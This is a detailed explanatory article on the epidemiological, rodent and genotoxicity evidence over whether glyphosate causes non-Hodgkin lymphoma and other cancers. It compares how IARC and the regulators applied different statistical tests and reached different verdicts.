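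Errors of this kind usually pull the relative risk towards 1.0 when they are equally common among the sick and the healthy. Suppose glyphosate raised the rate of NHL by half, and 800 of every 1,000 applicators used it. If the researchers recorded one in ten users as non-users and one in ten non-users as users, the "never used" group would contain 180 real non-users and 80 users, and the "used" group would contain 720 users and 20 non-users. The disease rate would be 1.15 times the true rate for non-users in the "never used" group and 1.49 times that rate in the "used" group. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a relative risk of 1.29 instead of 1.5.

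Misclassification could therefore have hidden part of a real effect, or all of a small one, but it is less likely to have hidden a doubling of risk. Andreotti and colleagues also repeated their analysis in several ways, including with additional exposure information, and the results did not change. The missing interviews are a good reason not to treat 0.87 as precise, but they are not evidence that the true figure is well above 1.0.

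Missing data had already complicated the 2004 report's results for multiple myeloma, a cancer of plasma cells. Users had a relative risk of 1.1 among all 54,315 applicators but 2.6 (0.7 to 9.4) among the 40,719 who had answered every question needed for full adjustment. Farmer, Lash and Acquavella (2005), in *Glyphosate Results Revisited*, asked for more checks on this result. Farmer worked for Monsanto, and Acquavella had retired from it. De Roos, Svec and colleagues (2005), in a reply under the same title, pointed out that they had presented the finding as tentative. Sorahan (2015), in *Multiple Myeloma and Glyphosate Use*, re-analysed the data and found that most of the excess disappeared when he kept the full group.

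### Farmers who spray one thing spray others

Confounding occurs when something else that goes along with an exposure causes the disease. In the AHS, 16% of applicators who had never used glyphosate had used the insecticide diazinon, compared with 40% of the heavier glyphosate users. For the weedkiller 2,4-D, the figures were 53% and 85%. Lunn and colleagues list diazinon among the risk factors for NHL, along with the herbicide family that includes 2,4-D. If diazinon or 2,4-D causes lymphoma, glyphosate users will have more lymphoma whether or not glyphosate contributes.

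The North American Pooled Project, which merged the Canadian and US case-control studies, gives the clearest example of how adjusting for other pesticides changes the result. Pahwa and colleagues published its glyphosate results in 2019, based on 1,690 cases and 5,131 controls. The odds ratio for any use of glyphosate was 1.43 (1.11 to 1.83) before they adjusted for other pesticides and 1.13 (0.84 to 1.51) afterwards, so the adjustment removed more than two thirds of the apparent excess. For men who handled glyphosate on more than two days a year, the odds ratio fell from 2.42 to 1.73 (1.02 to 2.94). This is the best evidence for an effect in the pooled data, although a rising trend with total lifetime days of use did not hold after the same adjustment.

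Adjusting for other pesticides doesn't always lower the estimate. In *Pesticide use and risk of non-Hodgkin lymphoid malignancies in agricultural cohorts*, Leon, Schinasi and colleagues (2019) pooled the AHS with cohorts from France and Norway, a total of 316,270 people, through a consortium called AGRICOH. They estimated exposure partly from which crops people grew. They found no association between glyphosate and NHL overall (interval 0.77 to 1.18), but they did find a raised risk of diffuse large B-cell lymphoma, a common and fast-growing subtype (1.36, 1.00 to 1.85). In the Norwegian cohort, adjusting for farm animals and other pesticides raised the estimate for that subtype from 1.26 to 1.67.

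The result for large B-cell lymphoma would be more persuasive if other studies had repeated it. In *Occupational exposure to glyphosate and risk of lymphoma*, Meloni, Satta and colleagues (2021) compared 867 Italian lymphoma patients with 774 hospital controls. They found no excess of large B-cell lymphoma (odds ratio 0.8) but a high odds ratio for follicular lymphoma (3.7, 1.06 to 12.8). In 2022 De Roos, Fritschi and colleagues pooled ten studies from an international lymphoma consortium, eight of which had glyphosate data, and also saw a possible excess of follicular lymphoma (1.48, 0.98 to 2.25). AGRICOH's estimate for that subtype was 0.79. When researchers test several subtypes, a few high results will appear by chance, and so far the high results have not all been for the same subtype. In the Italian study, 38% of the people invited as controls refused, compared with 7% of the patients,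 and that alone could distort the comparison if farmers were more or less willing than others to take part.

Little new evidence has appeared since then. Gagnier and O'Connor searched two large databases up to February 2026 and found no eligible study published after 2022. Lunn's team, preparing a federal review of the human evidence, excluded a 2025 study by Taiba and colleagues because it compared places instead of individuals (an ecological study). They also cite work by Parks and colleagues (2026) that associates glyphosate herbicides with autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. Autoimmune disease is a strong risk factor for NHL, so this work suggests a possible route to lymphoma, but it is not direct evidence about lymphoma. Urine tests are unlikely to settle the matter soon, because the body clears half of any glyphosate in about five to ten hours, so a single sample reveals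 little about years of spraying.

### Averaging the studies

When studies disagree, researchers often combine them in a meta-analysis, which is a weighted average. The standard method gives each study a weight equal to one divided by its variance, so precise studies count for more. The calculation uses natural logarithms, so that a halving of risk balances a doubling:

- standard error = (ln upper limit − ln lower limit) ÷ 3.92
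- weight = 1 ÷ (standard error)²
- ln pooled estimate = sum of (weight × ln estimate) ÷ sum of weights

Combining the result for the heaviest users in the AHS (0.87, 0.64 to 1.20) with that for men in the North American project who handled glyphosate on more than two days a year (1.73, 1.02 to 2.94) gives 1.04, with an interval of 0.79 to 1.36. The AHS result has a logarithm of −0.139, a standard error of 0.160 and a weight of 38.9. The corresponding North American figures are 0.548, 0.270 and 13.7. The weighted average of the logarithms is (38.9 × −0.139 + 13.7 × 0.548) ÷ 52.6 = 0.040, which converts back to 1.04. The interval comes from the standard error of that average, which is 1 ÷ √52.6, or 0.138.

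That result depends on which exposures are compared. Because cancer takes years to develop, many analysts apply a lag, meaning they ignore recent exposure. With a 20-year lag, the AHS estimate for the heaviest users is 1.12 (0.83 to 1.51). The table repeats the calculation with other published figures from the same two projects. Andreotti and colleagues did not publish a single estimate covering everyone who had ever used glyphosate, so the first row uses the one from the 2004 report.

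| AHS estimate | North American estimate | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Any use: 1.1 | Any use: 1.13 | 1.12 (0.87–1.45) |
| Heaviest users, no lag: 0.87 | Over 2 days a year: 1.73 | 1.04 (0.79–1.36) |
| Heaviest users, 20-year lag: 1.12 | Over 2 days a year: 1.73 | 1.24 (0.96–1.61) |
| Heaviest users, 20-year lag: 1.12 | Over 2 days a year, not adjusted for other pesticides: 2.42 | 1.38 (1.07–1.78) |

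An analyst could report either no effect or a statistically significant 38% increase from the same two projects. Using a lag is reasonable, although nobody knows the right length for lymphoma. Lunn and colleagues cite estimates of 2 to 10 years for how long the disease takes to develop. But leaving out the adjustment for other pesticides is hard to defend, because the adjustment changed the North American results so much. In the second row, 0.87 and 1.73 are further apart than chance would easily explain, so their average may not describe either group of farmers well.

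The published meta-analyses differ for similar reasons. Schinasi and Leon got a relative risk of 1.5 in 2014, partly from estimates that did not adjust for other exposures. IARC's panel repeated the calculation with more fully adjusted Swedish estimates and got 1.3. Chang and Delzell also got 1.3 in 2016, in the review whose draft Heydens had annotated. Zhang and colleagues then combined the most heavily exposed group from each study, where one was available, and got 1.41. They argued that a real effect should be easiest to see in those people, and said they had chosen the comparison in advance. Kabat and colleagues reworked that analysis in 2021 and also got 1.41 with a 20-year lag, but 1.25 with a 15-year lag. Donato, Rana and Boffetta, each with colleagues, published further meta-analyses in 2020 and 2021.

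| Meta-analysis | Any use | Highest exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Schinasi and Leon, 2014 | 1.5 (1.1–2.0) | – |
| Chang and Delzell, 2016 | 1.3 (1.0–1.6) | – |
| IARC, 2017 | 1.3 (1.03–1.65) | – |
| Zhang, 2019 | 1.30 (1.03–1.64) | 1.41 (1.13–1.75) |
| Donato, 2020 | 1.03 (0.86–1.21) | – |
| Rana, 2020 | 1.14 (0.94–1.39) | – |
| Boffetta, 2021 | 1.05 (0.90–1.24) | 1.15 (0.72–1.83) |
| Kabat, 2021 | 1.05 (0.87–1.28) | 1.41 (1.13–1.76) |
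| Gagnier and O'Connor, 2026 | 1.11 (0.98–1.27) | 1.18 (0.97–1.44) |

Most estimates published since 2020 put the relative risk for any use of glyphosate between 1.0 and 1.15, lower than the 1.3 that IARC considered. Estimates for heavy use remain higher, but "heavy" means more than two days a year in one study and the top quarter of professional applicators in another. Zhang's high-exposure average also includes studies that reported only whether people had used glyphosate at all.

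Gagnier and O'Connor draw a stronger conclusion than their main results support. They write that heavier exposure was consistently associated with NHL, but their estimate of 1.18 from all the studies is not statistically significant. It rises to 1.47 (1.04 to 2.06) only after they remove two studies that reported a different measure, the hazard ratio. One of these followed people who already had NHL to see how long they survived, so it should not have been included in an analysis of who gets the disease. The other was AGRICOH, one of the largest sources of evidence against a link.

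They also used the North American project's estimate of 1.43 instead of its 1.13, arguing that the more fully adjusted model had too many variables for its 113 exposed cases. But the rule of thumb they invoke normally counts all the cases in a model, and there were 1,690. Their objection to relying on small numbers is fair, but using the less adjusted estimate brings back the confounding that Pahwa and colleagues had tried to remove.

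### What "limited evidence" means

IARC's Preamble provides four ratings for evidence from human studies. "Sufficient" means that the panel considers a causal relationship established and can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. "Inadequate" means that the studies are too weak or inconsistent to support a conclusion either way. A third rating is for evidence suggesting that the agent does not cause cancer. "Limited" falls between "sufficient" and "inadequate" and requires only that a causal explanation be credible. It covers everything from a faint but plausible signal to a nearly proven case.

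A pooled estimate of 1.3 with a lower limit of 1.03 fits that definition. IARC's panel pointed to studies in the United States, Canada and Sweden in which the excess persisted after adjustment for other pesticides. It acknowledged that the AHS had not found an excess, but the AHS then had only 92 cases. The panel could reasonably conclude that a causal explanation was credible.

EFSA's experts came to a similar view. They found "very limited evidence" of an association between glyphosate products and NHL, and called the human studies inconclusive overall. EPA's staff concluded that they could not determine from the available data whether there was an association, because the results conflicted and chance or bias could explain the positive ones. On IARC's scale, this conclusion would be close to "inadequate", one step below "limited". *Cancer and occupational exposure to pesticides*, a review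 of earlier reviews, reports that three academic teams (Schinasi and Leon, Chang and Delzell, and Zhang and colleagues) also drew different conclusions from similar estimates. Chang and Delzell, like IARC, called the evidence "limited".

The word "limited" is misleading because IARC uses it to give weight to an association, while in ordinary English it plays one down. IARC's panel asked whether glyphosate was a credible explanation for the excess and said yes, while the regulators asked whether the studies had demonstrated an association and said no. Both answers are compatible with a relative risk of 1.3 and an interval that barely excludes 1.0. The bodies had read mostly the same studies and agreed about their main weaknesses, so their conclusions about the human evidence were only about one step apart. IARC could not have put glyphosate in Group 2A on the human evidence without support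 from the animal and mechanistic evidence.

### The results that IARC could not use

Two years before the IARC meeting, the AHS researchers had newer results. *Lymphoma risk and pesticide use in the Agricultural Health Study* (Alavanja, Hofmann and colleagues, 2013), a draft dated 15 March 2013 that Blair co-wrote, included data on glyphosate. According to Rider, the version the team published in 2014 left out glyphosate and several other chemicals. Under IARC's publication rule, the panel therefore had to use the 2004 report.

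Monsanto's lawyers questioned Blair under oath in 2017. According to a Reuters report that June, he agreed that the unpublished data showed no evidence of an association between glyphosate and NHL, and that including them would have lowered the pooled relative risk and changed IARC's analysis. He said the researchers had left glyphosate out of the 2014 paper because there was too much material for one article.

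The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much difference the data could have made. Replacing the 2004 AHS estimate in IARC's average of 1.3 with Andreotti's result for the heaviest users lowers the average to 1.13 (0.92 to 1.38), which is no longer statistically significant. With the 20-year lag, it falls only to 1.25 (1.02 to 1.53). Andreotti's result is an imperfect substitute because the study followed the applicators for longer than the 2013 draft could have, and the calculation mixes heavy use with any use. But it supports Blair's testimony that the average would have fallen. The panel might well have rated the human evidence "inadequate" if the average had been 1.13, but it could have kept "limited" at 1.25.

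The publication rule prevents a panel member from introducing results that nobody else has reviewed. Without it, Blair could have swayed the verdict with his own unfinished manuscript. But the rule also meant the panel had to assess the AHS from a report more than ten years old. The researchers did not publish their updated glyphosate results until November 2017, more than two and a half years after IARC's decision.

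## Animal studies: the same tumour counts under different statistical rules

IARC rated the animal evidence "sufficient". EFSA and EPA attributed the same tumours to chance or, in some mice, to extreme doses. Much of the argument concerns groups of about 50 mice in which two, three or four animals had a particular tumour.

In a standard study, a laboratory divides several hundred young rats or mice into a control group and three dose groups, each with about 50 males and 50 females. The dosed animals eat feed mixed with glyphosate for 18 months to two years. Pathologists then examine around 20 organs and tissues from each animal and separately count benign tumours, such as adenomas, and malignant ones, such as carcinomas and sarcomas. Untreated rodents also develop tumours as they age, so researchers check whether the dosed animals develop more.

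IARC's panel gave most weight to kidney tumours and haemangiosarcomas (cancers of the cells that line blood vessels) in male CD-1 mice, a common laboratory strain. It also noted benign pancreatic tumours in male rats. The regulators had further mouse studies in which lymphomas increased. The table gives tumour counts from Tarazona and colleagues for male CD-1 mice in the four studies that the EU accepted. Each entry lists the counts from the control group to the top dose, with 48 to 51 mice per group. Of these studies, IARC relied on only those from 1983 and 1993.

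| Study | Daily dose (mg per kg of body weight) | Kidney tumours | Haemangiosarcomas | Malignant lymphomas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983, 24 months | 0, 157, 814, 4,841 | 1, 0, 1, 3 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 2, 5, 4, 2 |
| 1993, 24 months | 0, 100, 300, 1,000 | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 4, 2, 1, 6 |
| 1997, 18 months | 0, 165, 838, 4,348 | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 2, 2, 0, 6 |
| 2009, 18 months | 0, 71, 234, 810 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 2, 1 | 0, 1, 2, 5 |

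### Four tumours in fifty mice

In the 1993 study, four of the 50 males on the top dose had haemangiosarcomas, and none of the other 150 males did. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least this lopsided if glyphosate had no effect and four of the mice were going to develop the tumour whichever group they were in. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

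A pairwise test compares one dosed group with the control group. That leaves 100 mice, and the probability that all four tumours fall in the top-dose half is:

50/100 × 49/99 × 48/98 × 47/97 = 0.059

A trend test uses all four groups and asks whether tumours increase with dose. No arrangement of four tumours rises more steeply than having all of them in the top group, so the p-value is the probability of that arrangement among all 200 mice:

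50/200 × 49/199 × 48/198 × 47/197 = 0.0036

The pairwise result just misses significance, while the trend is clearly significant. The gap comes entirely from the 100 mice on the low and middle doses, none of which had the tumour. The trend test includes them as evidence that haemangiosarcomas are rare in such mice, while the pairwise test leaves them out. IARC reported an even smaller p-value for the trend, below 0.001, which matches a common approximation that works badly with so few tumours. Portier used the exact method and got 0.004.

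The pairwise test is also hard to pass with groups this small. If no control animal has the tumour, at least five animals in a group of 50 must have it for the result to be significant. Suppose glyphosate gave this cancer to 8% of males on the top dose and to no others. A study of this size would produce five or more cases only 37% of the time, so the pairwise test would usually miss the effect. The trend test needs only three or more cases, which would occur 77% of the time.

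EFSA and EPA both cited the lack of significant pairwise results when they discounted the trends. EPA's own cancer guidelines treat significance in either a trend test or a pairwise test as enough to rule out chance, according to *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely*, a report on a workshop about how agencies evaluate evidence. The workshop participants thought the animal evidence explained more of the disagreement over glyphosate than the agencies' different mandates did.

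The regulators argue that a p-value should not decide the matter alone. Replying to Portier's early reanalysis, EFSA (2017) said that assessors must also consider flaws in the studies and whether a result is biologically relevant. That is reasonable, but it doesn't make the pairwise result evidence against the trend. The pairwise test uses half of the same animals and is less sensitive, so its failure to reach 0.05 adds little information beyond what the trend test already took into account.

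Accepting either test also has a drawback, as the pancreatic tumours in male rats show. In order of increasing dose, starting with the controls, the groups in the 1990 study had 1, 8, 5 and 7 adenomas, with just under 60 rats in each. The groups in the 1981 study had 0, 5, 2 and 2, with about 50 rats in each. In both studies, the lowest-dose group had significantly more adenomas than the controls, but there was no significant trend across doses. For glyphosate to explain the 1981 counts, 3 mg/kg a day would have had to cause more tumours than a dose ten times as high. The regulators rejected these results because they lacked a dose-response relationship, and IARC's panel acknowledged that there was no trend and no sign of progression to cancer. Even Portier called the evidence equivocal, meaning that chance was as likely an explanation as glyphosate.

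### The missing kidney counts

The kidney tumours in the 1983 study had already divided EPA's reviewers in the 1980s. The laboratory's pathologist first counted 0, 0, 1 and 3 tumours in the control, low-, middle- and high-dose groups, which gives an exact trend p-value of 0.019. EPA then asked a group of pathologists to re-examine the tissue. They reclassified three of the tumours as malignant and added one in a control mouse. The added tumour changed the counts to 1, 0, 1 and 3 and raised the p-value to 0.065, so the trend was no longer statistically significant.

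IARC's monograph gives 0.034 for those final counts, because the panel again used the approximation. Portier and Robert Tarone, a retired statistician and one of IARC's sharpest critics, both calculated 0.065. The panel also relied on the tumour's rarity, citing a database in which only one of 725 untreated male CD-1 mice had this type of kidney tumour.

Tarone's main complaint was that the panel had left out tumour counts. *Comments on the IARC classification of glyphosate as a probable human carcinogen* (Tarone, 2018) summarises his case for a committee of the US House of Representatives. He accepted IARC's focus on hazard and its choice of studies, but objected to how the panel had used them. The monograph states that no kidney data were available for females in the 1983 study, but the data existed and showed no kidney tumours in any female group. It does not mention kidney tumours in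 the 1993 study, where the four male groups had 2, 2, 0 and 0, a significant downward trend (p = 0.042). Both sets of counts were in *Evaluation of carcinogenic potential of the herbicide glyphosate*, the 2015 review by Greim, Saltmiras and colleagues, which the panel had read but declined to evaluate.

This omission is serious because, across the two studies, 3 of 99 control males had kidney tumours, compared with 3 of 100 males given the top doses. Three cases in 99 untreated mice also make a background rate of one in 725 hard to believe for these laboratories. For a "sufficient" rating, IARC's rules normally require an increase in malignant tumours in two species or in two independent studies, and Tarone argued that the glyphosate rating rested mainly on these two mouse studies. Without the kidney tumours, it would have depended mostly on the haemangiosarcomas.

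But Tarone went too far in concluding that the two studies gave no evidence of a kidney effect. He described the doses in the 1993 study as "slightly lower", but its top dose was about a fifth of that in the 1983 study. A negative result at 1,000 mg/kg cannot rule out an effect at 4,841 mg/kg. He also argued that the rodent studies did not justify even a "limited" rating, but the missing kidney counts do not explain the haemangiosarcomas.

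### Tumours in other laboratories' untreated animals

IARC's panel used historical controls to strengthen the kidney result, while EFSA's experts used them to weaken the haemangiosarcoma result, because 8% was within the range that the testing laboratory had recorded in untreated mice. Checking such records is sound because a control group of 50 can have unusually few tumours by luck, which makes a normal count in a dosed group look high. Tarazona and colleagues prefer records from the same laboratory at around the same time, because strains, diets and pathologists' habits change.

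The weakness lies in using the range. Portier cites a background rate of 2.1% for haemangiosarcomas in two-year studies. At that rate, about one in 48 untreated groups of 50 animals would have four or more cases (8%) by chance. A laboratory with 40 such groups on file would more likely than not have at least one with that many cases, and could then describe any later result of 8% as within its historical range. As the laboratory adds groups, the range can widen but never narrow, even if the average stays the same. IARC therefore advises against dismissing a significant increase because it falls within the historical range.

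Portier instead used a test, devised by Tarone decades earlier, that combines a trend with the average and spread of the historical rates. It lowered the p-value for the 1983 kidney tumours from 0.065 to 0.008. The method is better than checking against the historical range, but it still assumes that the historical animals resemble those in the study. If pathologists examined the kidneys more closely in the 1983 study than in the older ones, the test will exaggerate the effect.

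### Doses of several grams per kilogram

The kidney tumours were most common at very high doses. Across the four studies in the table, they occurred in 3 of 200 control males, 3 of 502 males on doses up to 1,000 mg/kg, and 5 of 100 on doses above 4,000 mg/kg. The two highest-dose groups ate feed that was 3% or 4% glyphosate by weight. A 70 kg person would have to eat about 340 g of glyphosate a day to match a dose of 4,841 mg/kg.

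Tarazona and colleagues argue that such doses can cause tumours indirectly. If a chemical kills enough cells, the surrounding tissue has to regrow, and the extra cell division creates more opportunities for cancer. A lower dose that leaves the tissue intact would not have this effect. Mice on the highest doses showed signs of toxicity, including lower body weight, liver and bladder changes in one study and severe digestive problems in the other. In the 1983 study, more males also survived to the end on the top dose than in the control group (26 of 50, compared with 20), so more of them lived long enough to develop tumours of old age.

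International test guidelines suggest 1,000 mg/kg a day as a limit dose. Portier points out that the guideline he cites covers when a laboratory can stop testing higher doses and contains no instruction to ignore tumours above the limit. When assessors exclude a dose group, it is usually because the dose exceeded the maximum tolerated dose, the most that animals can take without serious toxicity. Portier wrote in 2020 that neither EFSA nor EPA had found that any study exceeded the maximum tolerated dose. But Tarazona and colleagues, who worked on the European review, had stated in 2017 that the two highest mouse doses exceeded it.

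Portier also found kidney damage in several of the mouse studies, including wasting of the tubules in the 1997 study. He treats the damage as support for a cancer effect, but it also fits the regulators' account of damage followed by regrowth. In 2016 JMPR, the United Nations pesticide panel, concluded that glyphosate does not cause cancer in rats but could not rule out that very high doses cause cancer in mice, which put it closer to IARC on this point than the other official reviewers were.

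The high-dose argument is much weaker for the haemangiosarcomas in the 1993 study. Those mice received 1,000 mg/kg, the suggested limit, and IARC's monograph reports no effect on their body weight or survival. The argument doesn't apply to the lymphomas in the 2009 study, where the top dose was 810 mg/kg and the assessors saw no signs of toxicity.

### Lymphomas and a suspected virus

Lymphoma in mice resembles non-Hodgkin lymphoma in people, according to Portier, so an increase in mice would fit the human evidence that concerned IARC. In the 2009 study, lymphomas rose with dose, from 0 to 1, 2 and then 5 cases in groups of 51 mice. Portier's trend test gives a p-value of 0.007.

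Tarazona and colleagues again report no significant pairwise difference, but here the result depends on whether the test is one-sided or two-sided. A one-sided test checks only whether the dosed group had more tumours, while a two-sided test also allows for the possibility that glyphosate prevents them. For five cases in 51 dosed mice against none in 51 controls, the one-sided p-value is 0.028, which is significant, and the two-sided p-value is 0.056, which is not. The haemangiosarcoma calculation above is one-sided, so it already uses the version more favourable to finding an effect.

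The regulators had a better argument from the other studies. At doses between 814 and 1,000 mg/kg, the other three experiments had 4, 0 and 6 cases of lymphoma in groups of 50 males. The 1983 study had only two cases at a dose six times the top dose in the 2009 study. When Portier combined the four studies, the trend for males was not significant (p = 0.093), and the studies differed by more than chance would explain. He found a significant trend in the 18-month studies (p = 0.005) but not in the 24-month studies (p = 0.686). Lymphomas that arise naturally in older mice might hide an effect, but none of the four control groups had more than a few.

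The 2001 study used Swiss albino mice, and lymphomas were much more common. Of the 50 males in each group, 10, 15, 16 and 19 had them, from the controls to the top dose. Portier's trend test is not significant (p = 0.064), but the pairwise test comparing the top dose with the controls is (p about 0.04), so the regulators could not have discounted this study for lacking a significant pairwise result. They excluded it because they believed a virus had infected the colony, including the controls.

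Some viruses cause lymphoma in mice, so an infection would be a good reason to distrust the study. Portier replies that EPA documented no infection and that the laboratory's report contains no sign of one. A virus that affected all the groups equally would have raised the number of lymphomas in each and made any effect of glyphosate harder to see. But it could have produced a false increase if it spread more among the dosed mice, perhaps because glyphosate had weakened them or because of where their cages stood. Without evidence on which animals, if any, were infected, neither side can show what effect a virus had.

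### Whether the studies agree

A chemical that causes a particular tumour should usually do so again when another laboratory tests it in the same strain. EPA and EFSA both argued that the tumours did not recur in this way. Their best example is haemangiosarcoma. Four of 50 males had it at 1,000 mg/kg in the 1993 study, but none of 49 did at 4,841 mg/kg in the 1983 study, which lasted just as long. In the 2009 study, the control group had more cases than the top-dose group.

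Portier objected that the agencies had compared raw counts by eye, although the laboratories used different diets, substrains and study lengths. EPA's own outside panel had recommended a pooled analysis, and he carried one out with this model:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = αᵢ + β × dose

Here p is an animal's probability of having the tumour, αᵢ sets the background rate in study i, and β is the effect of each extra unit of dose, assumed to be the same in every study. If β is significantly above zero, the studies taken together show tumours increasing with dose. A second test checks whether the model would fit better with a separate β for each study.

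The pooled trend for kidney tumours in male CD-1 mice was significant (p < 0.001), and the studies did not differ significantly from one another. This analysis included the 1993 counts that IARC had left out and a fifth study, from 1999, in which males ate up to 7,470 mg/kg a day. Without that top dose, which reduced survival, the p-value was 0.011. Portier's result counters Tarone's claim that the kidney evidence disappears once all the counts are included, but it does not resolve the objection to very high doses. In the four studies in the table, only the groups that ate more than 4,000 mg/kg had more kidney tumours than their controls.

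For haemangiosarcomas, the pooled trend was significant (p = 0.033), but the studies also differed significantly from one another (p = 0.007), so a single slope describes them badly. Portier still put this tumour in his highest category, "clear evidence". That seems too strong, because the 1983 study found no increase at nearly five times the dose.

His most consistent result was for a tumour that had played little part in the dispute. Keratoacanthomas, which are usually benign skin growths, increased significantly in male Sprague-Dawley rats in three of four studies, with p-values of 0.042, 0.047 and 0.029. The fourth study used much lower doses and had none. The regulators' statement that other studies did not reproduce the tumours doesn't hold for keratoacanthomas.

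One reason may be that the regulators never calculated many of the trends. According to Portier, EPA discussed only 12 of the 37 significant tumour increases he identified. The laboratories' original reports had relied mainly on pairwise tests, and he suspects that the agencies took their lists of tumours from those reports. If so, EPA and EFSA relied partly on an incomplete list of results when they judged consistency.

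### How many tests, and how many false alarms

If a chemical has no effect on any of 20 tumour types, testing each at the 0.05 level should still produce about one significant result on average. The glyphosate studies involve hundreds of combinations of tumour, sex and study, so some of the increases must be due to chance. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem, and to correct for it they first have to decide how many tests to count.

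That number was disputed in the US litigation. Chris Corcoran, a statistician testifying for Monsanto, counted 1,016 p-values. In *Rebuttal report of Chris Portier* (2017), written for the plaintiffs, Portier replied that Corcoran had counted some tumours more than once and that only 847 distinct tests were possible. He argued that only the 319 of these with at least three affected animals should count, because rarer tumours cannot produce a significant trend. For example, two tumours in 200 mice, both in the top dose group, give a p-value of 0.062. At the 0.05 level, about 51 false positives would be expected from 1,016 tests, 42 from 847 and 16 from 319.

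In his 2020 paper, Portier counted 496 tests, 41 of which were significant, when about 25 would be expected by chance. He put the probability that all 41 were false positives at 0.001. But he counted benign tumours, malignant tumours and the two combined as separate tests, although they involve the same animals. He also compared tumours with historical controls only in selected cases. Both choices could have inflated the number of positive results. However, exact tests of rare tumours produce false positives less than 5% of the time, so the expected number was probably below 25.

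*Accounting for Multiple Comparisons in Statistical Analysis of the Extensive Bioassay Data* (Crump, Crouch and colleagues, 2020) avoids this counting by using a permutation test. A computer repeatedly reassigns the animals to dose groups at random, keeping each animal's tumours together, and recalculates all the trends. This shows how many significant results would appear if the dose made no difference. Crump's team applied the test in two ways to ten rodent studies, including those in which IARC had found evidence of cancer.

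| Result tested | Probability of a result at least as strong by chance |
|---|---|
| Smallest p-value in all the studies | 0.26 or 0.17 |
| Number of p-values at or below 0.05 | 0.08 or 0.12 |
| Number of p-values at or below 0.01 | 0.06 or 0.08 |

None of these results is significant. They also make the haemangiosarcoma trend less impressive, because a few hundred tests of a harmless substance could easily produce one p-value of 0.0036. The team found more evidence of tumours decreasing with dose than increasing, which is hard to explain if glyphosate causes cancer in many organs. Lower body weight at high doses might explain some of the decreases, since thinner rodents tend to develop fewer tumours.

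Crump and colleagues concluded that there was "no strong evidence" that glyphosate causes cancer in animals. That wording fits probabilities of 0.06 to 0.12, which are low enough to leave some suspicion. Testing all tumours together can also hide a real effect on one organ among many null results. Still, their method handles the overlap between tests better than Portier's calculation, and his figure of 0.001 almost certainly overstates the evidence against chance.

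Like Portier, Kenny Crump had an earlier part in the dispute. EPA (2017) lists him as a member of the outside panel that reviewed the agency's draft. But Crump and colleagues released the data for individual animals, so others can repeat the permutations with different assumptions.

### The Ramazzini Institute's rats

The older studies began with young or adult animals and mostly used doses far above what people eat. In 2025 Panzacchi and colleagues at the Ramazzini Institute, a cancer research centre in Bologna, published a study that used lower doses. They exposed Sprague-Dawley rats through their mothers from the sixth day of gestation and continued exposing the offspring until they were two years old.

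The rats received glyphosate in their drinking water at 0.5, 5 or 50 mg/kg a day. The lowest dose is the amount the EU considers safe for a person to consume every day for life, and the highest is the level at which EU assessors had found no harm in animals. Other groups received the same doses of glyphosate in a commercial product, either Roundup Bioflow from Europe or RangerPro from the United States. The researchers reported significant increases in benign and malignant tumours at several sites with all three treatments. These included leukaemia, and about 40% of the leukaemia deaths in the treated groups occurred before the rats were a year old.

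If the findings are correct, the regulators' objection to very high doses does not apply to them, because the top dose was one twentieth of that in the 1993 mouse study. Leukaemia in young rats is also hard to dismiss as a disease of old age. But European agencies have questioned the leukaemia diagnoses, which the researchers defend. In 2006, EFSA raised a similar problem with the institute's work on the sweetener aspartame, concluding that chronic lung disease in the rats could explain their lymphomas and leukaemias. Inflammation can fill tissue with white blood cells that resemble cancer under a microscope. Outside pathologists could settle the dispute by re-reading the slides without knowing which rats received glyphosate.

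Even if the diagnoses are correct, the results conflict with the earlier rat studies. In two of those studies, Sprague-Dawley rats received more than 1,100 mg/kg a day, over 20 times the Ramazzini top dose. Portier's long list of significant trends does not include leukaemia. Exposure before birth might explain the difference, because developing animals can be more sensitive. The Ramazzini study also has a multiple comparisons problem, with nine treated groups, two sexes and many tumour sites. A second laboratory could check whether the early leukaemias recur by repeating the prenatal exposure and naming leukaemia as the main outcome before the study starts.

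## Cell and DNA studies: what counts as evidence of a mechanism

The rodent tumours could be due to chance or to glyphosate. Studies of cells and DNA can make one explanation more plausible, because DNA damage is an obvious way for a chemical to start a cancer. These studies can't replace tumour data, since cells repair much of the damage to their DNA and many badly damaged cells die before they can form a tumour.

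IARC's panel searched this evidence for ten "key characteristics", properties that known human carcinogens tend to have. *IARC's Evaluation of Glyphosate* (Portier, 2016) reports that the panel rated the evidence "strong" for two of them, genotoxicity and oxidative stress, and weak for three others, including suppression of the immune system. It found no data on four. Glyphosate lacks the tenth because it is not electrophilic, which means that, unlike many carcinogens, it does not bind readily to DNA. Any damage would probably be indirect.

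Because the list comes from known carcinogens, it shows what they have in common but not how often harmless chemicals share those properties. The EU assessors worked in a different order. They tested for genotoxicity separately but, according to Tarazona and colleagues, saw no need to investigate other mechanisms after concluding that glyphosate did not cause tumours in animals.

### What the tests detect

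| Test | What researchers look for | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterial mutation (Ames) test | Bacteria that regain the ability to grow without a nutrient | The chemical can change genes permanently, at least in bacteria |
| Micronucleus test | Pieces of chromosome, or whole ones, left outside the nucleus after a cell divides | Cells have broken or lost chromosomes, which they can rarely put right |
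| Comet assay | Broken DNA that an electric field pulls out of the nucleus into a "tail" | The DNA has breaks at that moment, which the cell may still repair |
| Markers of oxidative stress | Oxidised DNA or fats, or depleted antioxidants | Reactive oxygen compounds have exceeded the cell's defences, with or without lasting harm to genes |

Pure glyphosate was consistently negative in the bacterial tests that IARC reviewed, which is good evidence that it does not directly mutate genes. But bacteria don't sort chromosomes as animal cells do, so these tests can miss a chemical that breaks chromosomes or causes cells to lose them.

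The comet assay gave nearly the opposite result. All seven comet experiments on human cells in IARC's tables found more DNA breaks after exposure to pure glyphosate, although one found them only when the researchers also added hydrogen peroxide. The evidence of chromosome damage in human cells was weaker. One experiment on white blood cells found no visible breaks or rearrangements at 1,015 micrograms per millilitre (µg/mL). Another found extra micronuclei only at its highest concentration, 580 µg/mL, and only with liver enzymes added. A third found that chromosomes swapped more DNA between their strands at 1,000 µg/mL.

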